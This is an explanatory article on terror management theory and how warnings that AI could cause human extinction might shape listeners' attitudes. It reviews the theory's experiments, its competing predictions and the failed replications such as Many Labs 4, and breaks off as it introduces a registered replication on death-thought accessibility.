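# Terror management theory and warnings of human extinction from AI

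## What is terror management theory, and how is it tested?

Terror management theory is a social psychology theory about how people live with the knowledge that they will die. According to the theory, they control their fear by maintaining their self-esteem and holding to a cultural worldview, the shared beliefs and values that make life seem ordered, meaningful and lasting. The American psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed it in the 1980s. *Death Denial*, Parry's (2015) profile of the three in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reports that by their own count more than 500 studies in over 25 countries have supported the theory.

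An *extinction warning* is a public message that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. People who issue such warnings usually hope for *precaution*, which here means support for slowing, regulating or stopping risky AI development, or action to that end. But the warning also reminds listeners of death, and the theory raises the question of whether that reminder changes how they respond. If the theory is right, some listeners will deal with the reminder by rallying to a nation, a religion or a faith in progress, and those loyalties may or may not favor precaution. The founders' own experiments asked people to think about their own deaths and had nothing to do with AI, so applying the theory to extinction warnings requires separate evidence.

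### From Becker to an experimental theory

The theory began with the books of Ernest Becker, a cultural anthropologist whose *The Denial of Death* (1973) won the Pulitzer Prize in 1974. Becker argued that human beings share with other animals a drive to stay alive, but also know that they will die, and could not function if they were always aware of it. So they live within a symbolic reality in which they matter and some part of them survives death. For a religious person that part may be an immortal soul. Others rely on symbolic immortality, the sense that something of oneself lives on through children, works, nation or culture. Greenberg told Parry that his own body would die, but that his identity lay in his writing, his effect on other people and his two children.

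At the time, most academics dismissed Becker's work as untestable speculation. Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon had studied self-esteem and prejudice as graduate students at the University of Kansas, and when they came across Becker in the early 1980s, they saw a common explanation for both. Solomon presented the theory to a conference of social psychologists in Utah in October 1984, and by Greenberg's recollection at least half the audience left before he finished. *American Psychologist* then rejected their paper, and an editor eventually explained that no one would take the ideas seriously until they had evidence. The three published the theory as a book chapter in 1986 and set out to gather evidence.

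### The two buffers

The theory's founders describe worldview and self-esteem as the two parts of an "anxiety buffer", and *Tales from the Crypt* (Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski, 1998) sets out how they fit together. A worldview explains where people came from, how they should live and what happens when they die, and it promises literal or symbolic immortality to those who live as it prescribes. Self-esteem is a person's belief that they meet the worldview's standards. A farmer in an agrarian culture may get it from growing large pumpkins, and an athlete elsewhere from winning an Olympic medal. Self-esteem cannot buffer anxiety alone, because a person who loses faith in the standards can no longer draw security from meeting them.

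The founders of the theory argue that feeling valuable calms the fear of dying because of an association formed in childhood. In their account, infants depend wholly on their parents for safety, and parents gradually make their affection conditional on good behavior, so children learn to associate being good with being safe and being bad with being helpless. As they come to understand that their parents are mortal too, they begin to associate safety with meeting the standards of the wider culture.

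Nobody can prove a worldview, so people judge its truth largely by how many others share it. Anyone who believes something else casts doubt on it and so weakens that part of the buffer. Terror management theory therefore became a theory about prejudice as well as death. Solomon and colleagues write that people respond to outsiders by belittling them, trying to convert them, absorbing a less threatening version of their beliefs or, at the extreme, killing them.

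Some critics reject the theory's starting point. Lee Kirkpatrick, an evolutionary psychologist, told Parry that natural selection would have removed any self-awareness that brought crippling terror, long before anyone could invent a religion to relieve it. The theory's founders reply that the knowledge of death was a by-product of a generally useful intelligence, and that the groups with the most compelling stories coped best and left more descendants. Neither side can run an experiment to settle this. The theory's claims about how people react to reminders of death are easier to test, and they are the ones that matter for extinction warnings.

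### Three hypotheses

*Mortality salience* is the state of a person who has just been reminded of their own death, usually by a short writing task. The mortality salience hypothesis is that if worldview and self-esteem protect people from the fear of death, a reminder of death should make them want more of that protection. They should then rate their own group and its values more favorably, and its critics more harshly. The founders call this reaction *worldview defense*. In an early test, Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues asked 46 students from Christian families to rate two fellow students, one apparently Christian and one apparently Jewish, on a scale from 6 to 42 (*Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, 1990). The control group rated the two about equally, giving the Christian student 27.7 and the Jewish student 28.9. Students who had first written about their own death gave the Christian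 student 30.3 and the Jewish student 26.5. On a separate list of negative stereotypes, the death group rated the Jewish student more negatively only if they had rated the Christian student first.

The anxiety-buffer hypothesis predicts that strengthening either part of the buffer should make people calmer when threatened. Solomon and colleagues describe an experiment in which students received a flattering or neutral report on their personality, which the researchers had written in advance, and then watched seven minutes of film showing either an autopsy and an electrocution or nothing threatening. Students with the neutral report felt more anxious after the death footage than after the harmless film, but students with the flattering report did not. A second study measured skin conductance instead of using a questionnaire, since people may misjudge or misreport their anxiety. Students who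 believed they had done unusually well on a word puzzle showed less arousal while waiting for electric shocks that never came. A later study tested the two hypotheses together and found that writing about death led people to defend their worldview, unless they had received a flattering report.

The third hypothesis concerns *death-thought accessibility*, which is how readily thoughts of death come to mind. Researchers often measure it by counting how many word fragments a person completes with death-related words, such as COFF_ _ as "coffin" instead of "coffee". If the buffer keeps thoughts of death away, then an attack on someone's worldview or self-esteem should raise the count even when nobody has mentioned death. In *A theoretical and empirical review of the death-thought accessibility concept*, Hayes, Schimel and colleagues (2010) sorted studies of accessibility into four groups, according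 to whether the raised accessibility came from a direct reminder of death, something people associate with death, a threat to the buffer or a person's disposition. Hart (2019), in *What's Death Got to Do With It?*, a chapter on the theory's critics, finds the support for all three hypotheses impressive, but notes that some critics consider the measures of accessibility unreliable or invalid. This doubt matters because the claim that death, and not some other worry, causes the effects depends heavily on this hypothesis.

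### The standard experiment

Most tests of the theory address the mortality salience hypothesis and follow a similar procedure. Participants come to a laboratory, or now often take part online, believing the study is about personality and attitudes. They fill in a few ordinary questionnaires that hide its purpose.

The experimenter then randomly assigns each person to one of two writing tasks. People in the death group answer two open questions. They describe how thinking about their own death makes them feel, then give a detailed account of what they expect to happen to them while they are dying and after they are dead. The control group answers two parallel questions about another topic, such as watching television, eating a meal or having dental pain.

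If reminders of death and of television have different effects, the cause may be death or any unpleasant subject. Dental pain is a better control because it is also unpleasant, which makes a difference harder to attribute to unpleasantness. Solomon and colleagues report studies in which reminders of death had a stronger effect than reminders of a coming exam, a public speech, a failure or even another person's death. Hart thinks these results are awkward for the theory. The prospect of failing an exam threatens self-esteem, which by the theory's own logic should bring death closer to mind and set off the defenses, so an exam should have an effect too. Other researchers have since found worldview defense after reminders of personal uncertainty. According to Hart, hardly anyone disputes that people cling to their beliefs under threat, but researchers disagree over whether thoughts of death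 underlie this reaction or are one threat among many.

Participants then complete a mood checklist, read a dull passage from a novel or search for words in a grid of letters, typically for a few minutes. Studies include this delay because the founders found no worldview defense when people gave their judgments straight after the writing task. In one experiment, worldview defense appeared in participants who searched for words about television but not in those who searched for words such as "coffin" and "skull". The founders concluded that the reaction begins once death has left conscious attention, so they distinguished proximal defenses against conscious thoughts of death from distal defenses such as worldview defense.

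Last, participants rate something that supports or attacks their worldview. In the best-known version, American students read two essays, both written by the researchers but presented as interviews with a Nobel Prize-winning political scientist at Harvard. The favorable essay acknowledged economic inequality and foreign policy mistakes but praised the country as a place for free thinkers. The hostile one granted the system some merits but called American support for democracy abroad a sham and suggested that a violent overthrow of the government was in order. The students rated how likable and knowledgeable each author was. Every group preferred the favorable author, and the gap between the two ratings is the measure of worldview defense. Solomon and colleagues report that the gap was wider among students who had written about death. Because the hostile essay suggested violent revolution,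 reactions to it may be a poor guide to how people treat milder critics.

### The judges study

*Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) reported the first published experiment on the theory. The researchers recruited municipal court judges in Tucson, Arizona, and told them the study was about personality, attitudes and bond decisions. A bond is the sum a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. The researchers chose judges because their training should lead them to decide such cases on the facts, and they chose a prostitution charge because it would offend many people's moral convictions.

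Of the 24 judges who received a packet, 22 returned it, 15 men and 7 women. Each packet held some standard personality questionnaires, a checklist of current mood, a case file and a bond form. Half the packets also contained the two questions about death, under the title "Mortality Attitudes Personality Survey". The other packets had nothing in their place. The case file closely copied the papers that judges in the city normally received. It gave the charge and the woman's address, work record and length of residence, and included a copy of the citation and a note in which the prosecutor opposed releasing her without bond. The bond form added that she had been convicted of prostitution six months earlier and had never failed to appear in court.

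Judges who had written about death set an average bond of $455, compared with $50 among those who had not, which Parry gives as the typical amount. The mood checklist showed no difference between the groups, so the researchers thought it unlikely that the death questions had simply put the judges in a bad mood. They interpreted the higher bonds as worldview defense, with the judges giving a harsher punishment to a woman who had broken one of their culture's moral rules.

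Rosenblatt and colleagues ran five further experiments with students, which closed some of the gaps. If worldview defense explains the result, only people who disapprove of prostitution should become harsher, and the second experiment found roughly that. Students who disapproved set bonds of $414 after writing about death and $78 otherwise, compared with $146 and $118 among students with more favorable attitudes. In the third, writing about death also raised the reward that students recommended for a woman who had helped the police catch a mugger, from $1,112 to $3,476, which a bad mood would not easily explain. The fifth experiment gave the control group a writing task about food, where before it had none, and the death group still set higher bonds ($474 against $220). However, the samples ranged from 32 to 83 students, every experiment used the same case of prostitution, and all six came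 from the theory's founders and their collaborators. Other laboratories have not always found worldview defense.

### How to read the size of an effect

Such experiments use different units, such as dollars or points on a scale, so researchers compare them using standardized effect sizes. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. At a *d* of 0.2, conventionally called small, the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 58% of the control group. At 0.5, a medium effect, the figure is about 69%. The statistic *g* is *d* with a slight downward correction for small samples, and *r* expresses the effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A 95% interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated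 a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. If an interval includes zero, the data are also consistent with no effect.

Rosenblatt and colleagues do not give the size of each group of judges or the spread of the bonds they set. If each group had 11 judges, the test statistic implies a large effect, with a *d* of about 0.92, a *g* of about 0.89 and an *r* of about 0.44. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 1.80, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. Bonds cannot fall below zero and the control group averaged only $50, so nearly all the variation must have come from the judges who wrote about death. Their standard deviation was probably near $600, which is more than their average bond. A few of them may have set very high bonds while others stayed near the usual $50. An experimenter would need about 390 people in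 each group to detect a true *d* of 0.2 four times out of five.

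## What does the theory predict that an extinction warning will do?

The prediction depends on timing. The theory's founders developed their distinction between proximal and distal defenses into a full model in *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999).

Proximal defenses come first. People may push the thought of death away, or accept it but deny that they are at risk, for instance by deciding that death is many years off. The theory's founders call these defenses rational because they address the threat itself, though they can still rest on false beliefs. *Die at the Right Time* (Darrell, 2018), a master's thesis on the timing of these effects, describes an experiment in which participants were told that emotional people die younger. Those who had just been thinking about death then described themselves as less emotional.

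Distal defenses deal with thoughts of death that have left awareness but could easily return. The founders borrowed this part of the model from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who found that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more once they stop trying. Wegner proposed that suppressing a thought takes both conscious effort and an unconscious check for signs of the thought, and that this check keeps the thought easy to recall when the effort ends. On this account, death-thought accessibility falls while people suppress thoughts of death and rises when they turn to something else. Because they do not notice the rise, they cannot reason about it, and they look instead for security in their worldview and self-esteem, even when this does nothing to keep them alive.

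The two kinds of defense can push people in opposite directions. In a 2004 study that Darrell summarizes, women who had just thought about death were more inclined to protect their skin from the sun. Some time after thinking about death, women whose self-esteem depended on their looks became more interested in tanning products. If extinction warnings work in the same way, a listener's first reaction may not reliably predict what they support an hour later.

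### One reader and one headline

Suppose a woman sees a headline about leading AI researchers warning that the technology could kill everyone, and it makes her think of her own death. The headline might not have that effect, because the end of humanity can seem abstract.

For the first minute or two, the model predicts proximal defenses. Menzies and Menzies (2020), in *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, give examples from the pandemic: turning off a report on the death toll, telling oneself that one is not in a high-risk group, and wiping down every surface at home. The woman on the train could close the article, or decide that the researchers are exaggerating or that the danger is decades away. *Proximal and Distal Defense*, a short overview of the model, describes people who adjust their beliefs until they can conclude they have many years left. Someone who has just read a forecast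 of disaster within ten years can do this by doubting the forecast.

She could also try to reduce the danger by signing a petition or writing to her representative. This precaution would be a proximal defense, and it is the response that people who issue warnings hope for. But a person who fears a virus can feel safer at once by washing her hands, while nothing a person does alone will make her noticeably safer from AI. Avoidance and denial may therefore be more common after an extinction warning than after a health warning.

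Ten minutes later, she is reading her email and no longer thinking about the headline. The model now predicts distal defenses. If she reads an article that attacks her country, she should judge its author more harshly than she would have the day before. If a politician promises that her country will lead the world in AI, she may like him more. She would not connect either reaction with the headline.

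The timing of these effects is not known precisely. Darrell varied the delay after writing about death in three experiments. In the first, with 180 students, those who had written about death recognized death-related words faster than the control group after 10 minutes, but not after 0, 5 or 15. In the second, 148 people online judged a flag burning and an immigrant's destruction of a day's crops on a scale from 1 to 7. The death group was harsher than the control group after 15 minutes (4.64 against 3.58), but more lenient after 5 minutes (3.19 against 4.20). In the third, with 345 people, writing about death had no effect on worldview defense after any delay. Other laboratories have also found evidence against the assumption that a delay is necessary.

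The theory offers even less guidance about how people will react by the evening. The experiments measure reactions over minutes, and Menzies and Menzies acknowledged in 2020 that the long-term effects of a death reminder were unknown. A single headline may have no effect by the evening, but if a colleague mentions it at lunch and the radio mentions it on the way home, each reminder could start the sequence again. Menzies and Menzies think this happened during the pandemic, because masks and daily death tolls reminded people of death almost constantly.

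A long documentary or lecture on extinction might have a different effect from a headline because it keeps the subject in mind. The theory's founders found no worldview defense in people who were still thinking about death, so a survey given right after a long message may detect only proximal defenses and miss any worldview defense that comes later.

### Which worldview will she defend?

Distal defenses draw on whatever the reader already values, so the theory alone cannot predict their content. If she is a patriot, she may become more attached to her country and more suspicious of its rivals. She might then oppose any slowdown that would let another country overtake hers, or she might favor precaution in the form of strict controls on foreign AI.

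A religious person may turn to her faith. Unlike a nation, heaven does not depend on the survival of the human species, so an extinction warning leaves the promise of literal immortality intact. Some believers may therefore see less need for precaution. Others may become more committed to protecting human life because they think their faith obliges them to.

A reader who believes in progress may respond with techno-optimism, the belief that technology will solve humanity's main problems, including those it creates. If her sense of a lasting and meaningful world rests on human ingenuity, a warning about AI is both a reminder of death and an attack on her worldview. The theory allows for her to seek comfort in the technology that threatens her, and she might conclude that only better AI can protect people from dangerous AI.

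Precaution can also be a distal defense, because caution is part of the worldview of an engineer who takes pride in safe design or an environmentalist who has long argued for restraint. *The influence of mortality reminders on cultural in‐group versus out‐group takeaway food* (McCabe and Erdem, 2021) cites evidence that a reminder of death makes people act on whatever their culture approves of. In one study, shoppers bought more nutritious food after thinking about death and about a healthy eater their culture admires. In another, people who had thought about death drank more of what they believed was alcohol at a weekend than on a weekday. The theory therefore predicts that an extinction warning will make the environmentalist support AI regulation more strongly and think worse of people who dismiss the warning.

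The petition signed on the train is an attempt to reduce the danger, so the motive may weaken as the signer stops thinking about it. Distal precaution, by contrast, should grow after a delay and could spread to other causes that a cautious person favors, such as stricter rules on chemicals. An experimenter who asked only about AI, and only once, could not distinguish the two motives.

The same warning could therefore make one reader more cautious and another less so. If a sample contained equal numbers of both kinds of reader, the average effect might be zero even though the warning affected nearly everyone. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure participants' values before showing them the warning.

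### When the culture itself may end

Besides reminding people of their own deaths, a warning of human extinction threatens symbolic immortality, which requires someone to survive. A patriot who fears her own death can take comfort in a nation that will outlast her, and a novelist can hope for future readers, but extinction would leave no nation and no readers.

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, raised this problem during the Cold War. He thought that people seek a lasting connection through family, religion, creative work, nature or transcendent experience (Kirkus Reviews, 1979, reviewing his book *The Broken Connection*), and that nuclear weapons threatened these connections. *The Death of Everyone* (Bregman, 2014), a paper on Lifton and Christian theology, summarizes his view that every form of symbolic immortality fails once people can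 imagine that everyone will die.

Lifton (1987) argued in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* that people often imagine the world going on without them, which is why they write wills and buy life insurance. But they have no experience that would help them imagine a world without any people, and he thought the mind rebelled against the attempt.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler separated dismay at the end of humanity from the fear of dying early. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to suppose that they would live a normal life span, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Although the asteroid would not shorten their own lives, Scheffler thought most people would be deeply dismayed, and many of their activities would seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers, for example, might lose their motivation, since a cure may take decades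 to find and is valuable mainly because it would help people for a long time.

The asteroid would also kill the audience's friends and children, and that alone could explain the dismay. To avoid this problem, Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody has to die early, but the last generation is growing old. James portrays widespread apathy and despair, which Scheffler found plausible. He concluded that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities if they knew that humanity was about to disappear. He called this the "afterlife conjecture", using "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death.

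Scheffler's account of nations and traditions closely resembles the idea of symbolic immortality. Traditions preserve what people value beyond a single lifetime, and a nation that survives lets its members imagine a future in which they would still feel at home. Doomsday would destroy both traditions and nations. If Scheffler is right, an extinction warning both reminds people of death and weakens the beliefs that, according to terror management theory, they use to cope with it.

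Scheffler offered all this as conjecture. He admitted that guesses about how people would react to such a strange situation are unreliable, and he limited his claims to people who, like him, do not believe in life after death. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that life could keep much of its value and meaning in both scenarios. An AI warning also differs from the asteroid. It describes a disaster that is only possible, so a reader can still hope that her culture will last. The disaster might also come in her lifetime, so she may be afraid mainly for herself and her family.

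### Three rival predictions

An extinction warning may make a reader defend her worldview more strongly than a reminder of her own death would. Extinction would also kill her children and end her country, so she may need more reassurance. Lifton saw something like this in the 1980s. He wrote that as people came to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war, some embraced the idea of winning "more fiercely", and imagined bankrupting the Soviet Union or being among the survivors who would repopulate the earth.

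Lifton interpreted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, in the same way. He thought the plan comforted Americans by denying that they were vulnerable, and that it relied on one technology to protect them from another. He accepted that such a system might stop some missiles but called the promise of total protection an illusion. Decades later, Lifton (2025) still used "nuclearism" for the embrace of nuclear weapons as a solution to human problems. A call to build more powerful AI as protection against AI would be a close parallel. But Lifton interpreted public debate and did not measure how people reacted to the threat. He was also active in the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, so he was hardly neutral about its opponents.

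An experiment testing this prediction would need to compare people who read an extinction warning with people who wrote about their own death and with a control group. After a delay, the extinction group should show the most worldview defense. Patriots should become more patriotic, and techno-optimists more optimistic about technology, than they would after an ordinary reminder of death.

*Weaker defense.* Believing in a culture protects people from the fear of death partly because they expect it to outlast them. If a warning makes them doubt this, they have less reason to defend the culture. *Apocalypse Now* (Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast, 2025) reports a pattern of this kind after an apocalyptic video. If a warning has this effect, thoughts of death should come to mind at least as easily as after an ordinary reminder of death, but worldview defense should be weaker. The drop should be largest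 among people who have come to doubt that their culture will survive, and smaller among those who believe in heaven.

A researcher could easily mistake a delay in worldview defense for this result. A vivid film about the end of the world may keep people consciously thinking about death for longer than a short writing task does, and according to the dual-process model they would not show the defense until those thoughts fade. Measuring it at several intervals after the film would help show whether it was only postponed. Even a real drop in defense would not necessarily be good for precaution, because people who no longer defend their nation may be as apathetic as the characters in James's novel.

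*Identification with humanity.* A danger that everyone shares may lead people to see themselves as members of one species. Lifton hoped people would develop a "species self", a sense of identity that includes all other human beings, and thought that awareness of nuclear winter was helping to spread it. (Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the earth until plants died.) McCabe and Erdem cite three studies in which thinking about climate change, another shared danger, directed people's defenses toward peaceful and cooperative attitudes.

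If this prediction is right, people who read an extinction warning should feel closer to humanity as a whole and treat foreigners more warmly, and they may give more support to international agreements on AI. To support the prediction, a study would have to find a stronger sense of belonging to humanity, because the weaker-defense prediction also implies a fall in nationalism. It is not obvious why that sense would grow, since extinction would destroy humanity along with every nation. One possible reason is that people can still prevent extinction, so someone who works to save the species can hope to live on through its survival. That hope should fade if the warning makes disaster seem inevitable.

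### Can the theory be refuted?

If an experiment finds that extinction warnings make people more nationalistic, a defender of the theory can say that a larger threat produced a stronger defense. If nationalism falls, the defender can say that the prospect of extinction undermined the culture's promise of permanence. If it stays the same, the defender can say that participants were still consciously thinking about death, or that some became more nationalistic and others less. All three results can be made to fit the theory, so none of them is evidence for it.

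The problem extends beyond extinction. Hart points out that practically everything people strive for, including nice cars and their children's success, can count either as staying alive or as a search for self-esteem and meaning. He also thinks no control condition can isolate death, because death threatens everything else people care about. Reminding people of death also reminds them that they will lose their relationships and their plans.

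Researchers have explained results that did not match their predictions in this flexible way. McCabe and Erdem surveyed 488 Americans in July 2020 and predicted that writing about death would make them rate American takeaway food as safer, and Chinese and Italian food as less safe. Only the ratings of American food changed, and the effect was small (*d* = 0.19). They suggested that the shared threat of the pandemic might have reduced hostility to other cultures. They had raised this possibility before reporting the data, but had no comparison group outside the pandemic to test it.

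Darrell's thesis contains a clearer case. When writing about death made people more lenient after five minutes, Darrell suggested that proximal defenses were still active. In the third experiment, he reported that death-thought accessibility linked the writing task to worldview defense, and took this as support for the theory. But his coefficients show that the people who recognized death-related words fastest favored the pro-American author less, whereas the theory predicts they would favor him more.

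Still, the three predictions rest on different assumptions that researchers can test. The stronger-defense prediction assumes that people still trust their culture to last after reading the warning, and the weaker-defense prediction assumes that they do not. Experimenters could ask participants directly. If those who had lost confidence in their culture's survival defended it the most, that would be evidence against the weaker-defense account. The theory also implies that what people valued beforehand should determine the direction of their response. If patriots, believers and environmentalists all reacted to the warning in the same way, that would count against the theory, provided the experimenters had specified the delay and direction of each effect in advance.

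The claim that the fear of death causes these reactions is harder to refute. Researchers could compare an extinction warning with an equally alarming one in which AI leaves everyone alive but permanently powerless. If people responded to both the same way, death would seem to play no special part. A defender of the theory could reply that the prospect of powerlessness threatens people's worldview and so brings death to mind as well. Only a good measure of death-thought accessibility could settle the question, and Hart does not think researchers have one.

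## Do other laboratories find worldview defense when they repeat the experiments?

Most recent attempts have not found worldview defense. Since 2015, teams unconnected with the theory's founders have repeated the standard experiment with larger samples. Several preregistered their work, meaning they publicly recorded their methods and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

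### Many Labs 4

Many Labs 4 brought together 21 American laboratories to repeat one experiment on terror management theory. When a replication fails, people often say that the new team lacked the expertise to run the study properly. The organizers planned to test this explanation by comparing laboratories that had help from the original authors with laboratories that did not. They chose terror management theory because they wanted a finding with strong support that might still depend on "tricks of the trade" (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019, *Many Labs 4*).

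The replicators chose to repeat the first study in a 1994 paper by Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two co-authors. In that study, Americans preferred the pro-American author to the anti-American one more strongly after thinking about their own death than after thinking about watching television.

The organizers randomly assigned about half the laboratories to work "in house", which meant designing their own versions of the study from the published description without consulting experts. The "author-advised" laboratories all followed one procedure, which included informal advice from several of the original authors. In the project's preprint, which covered 2,220 participants, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) reported that neither group of laboratories found that thinking about death increased worldview defense. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in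 Team Science*, give the overall effect in the final report of 2022 as *g* = 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. At that size, the average person in the death group would score higher than about 53% of the control group.

The project found no effect, so it could not show whether expert advice helps to produce one. It did weaken the argument that replications fail because researchers lack skill, since the people who knew the experiment best had helped to design half of the replications. Klein and colleagues admit that their procedure may have missed some subtle part of that expertise. They would consider that a problem too, because trained psychologists should be able to repeat a study from its published description.

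### The dispute over the preregistered plan

Pyszczynski, Chatard and Hirschberger objected in 2020 that the team had not followed its own plan. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, the three argued that the plan required at least 40 participants in each condition, or 80 at each site, and that the team had included smaller sites. When the three analyzed only the sites that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the same direction as in the original study.

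The objection is serious, because a preregistered plan protects against biased analysis only if researchers follow it. But it is not clear that including small sites would hide a real effect. Their results are imprecise, and a meta-analysis, which combines results from many sites, already gives imprecise results less weight. Excluding these sites mostly reduces the amount of data, unless they also ran the experiment badly.

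Hoogeveen and colleagues thought the plan and the theory left room for several defensible analyses. Researchers could include all participants, only white participants born in the United States, or only those who also identified strongly with American culture. They could set different minimum sizes for a site, and could keep or drop the in-house laboratories. They also had to decide what to do with people tested before the team posted its plan, and whether to apply the criteria for participants at every site. These choices produce 72 combinations, which yield 45 different data sets. Hoogeveen and colleagues analyzed all 45 in what is called a multiverse analysis.

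They used Bayes factors because a nonsignificant result on an ordinary test doesn't show whether the data are evidence of no effect or just too few to tell. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. A factor of 10 in favor of no effect means the results were ten times as likely if the reminder did nothing as if it had the kind of effect the researchers expected, here a *d* of around 0.4.

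With the choices Klein's team made in its main analysis, which covered 1,544 participants at 17 sites, the estimated effect was 0.02 and the Bayes factor favored no effect by about 5 to 1. Hoogeveen and colleagues' preferred analysis included 2,211 participants at all 21 sites. The estimated effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.12, and the Bayes factor favored no effect by about 10 to 1.

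Chatard's choices left seven author-advised sites and between 225 and 699 participants. The estimated effect was 0.08 for the whole group, 0.14 for white participants born in the United States, and 0.18 for those who also identified strongly with American culture. The theory predicts this order, since people should defend a culture only if they belong to it. But the intervals widened as the groups shrank, and the interval for the smallest group ran from −0.12 to 0.49. The Bayes factors were all close to 1, except that the one for the whole group weakly favored no effect, by about 2 to 1. Hoogeveen and colleagues judged that these exclusions left too little data for a firm conclusion. When they applied the same personal criteria at every site, the estimates were −0.04 and 0.05, and the pattern disappeared.

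Of the 45 data sets, 43 gave evidence against an effect. The other two favored one, but only by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and each used less than half of the participants. Many of the same people appear in several data sets, so the 43 results are not independent. The results also depend on the size of the effect the researchers expected. When they repeated the analysis with four other sets of expectations, 12 of the 180 analyses slightly favored an effect, mostly when they expected a small one. The reanalysis is therefore strong evidence against a medium effect and weaker evidence against a very small one.

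The team also softened its conclusions. In the first version, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), they wrote that effects between 0.03 and 0.18 would make the entire field uninformative, presumably because the field's typically small samples could hardly ever detect them. In the later version, they claimed only that most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect.

### Replications in Norway, Spain and the United States

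*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, carried out in 2015, 101 Norwegian psychology students wrote about either death or toothache in a laboratory. They later rated the writers of a patriotic essay and an unpatriotic one, both adapted from the American essays used by the theory's founders. On a nine-point scale, the death group rated the patriotic writer 2.3 points higher than the unpatriotic one, and the toothache group rated the patriotic writer 2.4 points higher. The difference between the groups (*d* = 0.04) was in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

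These students also read two essays about how Norway should respond to terrorism, one defending democratic rights and the other favoring surveillance and control. Sætrevik and Sjåstad added them because a harsher view of someone who insults one's country may only reflect hostility toward outsiders. If reminders of death make people defend their culture's values in general, they should also make Norwegians more favorable to democracy. Students reminded of death preferred the democratic essay more than the other students did, but the difference was small (*d* = 0.11) and not significant.

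This experiment had no standard delay task, although the students did other things between writing about death and rating the patriotic essays. Its sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 784 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and used a 20-item mood checklist as the delay and the founders' original essays. With about 390 people in each group, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2. The death group rated the pro-American essay 1.15 points higher than the other essay, and the control group rated it 1.17 points higher (*d* = 0.01). Given the sample size, the 95% interval should extend about 0.14 on either side of that *d*.

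Opposite reactions in different people do not seem to have cancelled out in the average. They would have made the ratings vary more in the death group, but the two groups' standard deviations were similar (1.99 and 1.95). Conservatives preferred the pro-American essay more than liberals did, but the reminder of death had no detectable effect on conservatives or liberals.

The American death group differed from the control group on one measure. When asked how they would divide a million-dollar lottery prize, participants who had written about death said they would give 12.7% to friends and charities, compared with 14.8% in the control group. Sætrevik and Sjåstad had predicted that the death group would be more generous, and the Norwegian students had leaned that way. The researchers warned against treating the American result as support for the theory, and noted that it could easily be explained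 afterwards as a proximal defense, with people holding on to money to protect themselves.

A team in Barcelona chose to repeat a finding that did not involve patriotism. In an experiment published in 2001 by Goldenberg, the theory's three founders and two other colleagues, people who had written about death gave higher ratings to an essayist who described humans as different from other animals. The founders argue that people find the idea of human uniqueness comforting because being an animal means dying like one. The effect was very large (*d* = 1.13), but it came from only 20 people, and the confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 2.07.

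Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated the experiment in person with 128 psychology students. On a nine-point scale, the death group rated the author 5.84 on average and the dental pain group 5.67, a difference of *d* = 0.09 (interval −0.26 to 0.44). The results were about 20 times as likely under no effect as under an effect like the original one. When the researchers assumed that smaller effects were more likely than larger ones, that ratio fell to 2.6. Their data are strong evidence against an effect as large as Goldenberg's but weak evidence against a small one. They registered their study only after analyzing the data, although the journal had accepted the article without seeing the results.

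Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, collected five studies that they had run for other purposes, including one in which some participants wrote about the end of all human life. The final samples totaled 897 people, mostly recruited online. Two of the studies repeated the founders' bond decision, but ordinary people set the bond instead of judges, up to a maximum of $1,000. In one, participants reminded of death set a higher average bond than the comparison group ($383 against $328), and in the other they set a lower one ($244 against $321). Neither difference was significant. Rosenblatt and colleagues had found that the reminder led to harsher bonds among people who disapproved of prostitution, but in these two studies participants' attitudes to prostitution did not change its effect.

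Participants in all five studies rated an anti-American author. In one study, people who had written about death rated him significantly more favorably than the control group did (4.14 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale), the opposite of worldview defense. When Treger and colleagues pooled 651 ratings from the five studies, the correlation between the death reminder and the ratings was close to zero, and it remained so when they added the bond decisions and measures of fear, for a total of 1,255 responses. Some exploratory analyses matched the theory for people with particular levels of self-esteem or religious belief, but these patterns did not hold in every study, and the researchers ran so many tests that a few were likely to match the theory by chance.

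These five studies deserve less weight than the others. None was preregistered, and the researchers combined them because all had failed, so the pooled result was bound to look discouraging. Sætrevik and Sjåstad mention stronger evidence, a 2021 registered report by Schindler and colleagues, in which three further experiments with established measures found no support for the effect.

### Does a delay bring death closer to mind?

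All these experiments tested the last step of the theory's explanation, that a reminder of death changes how people judge others. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step, which may work even if the last one fails. They examined whether the standard writing task makes death-related words come to mind more easily, and whether a delay strengthens that effect.

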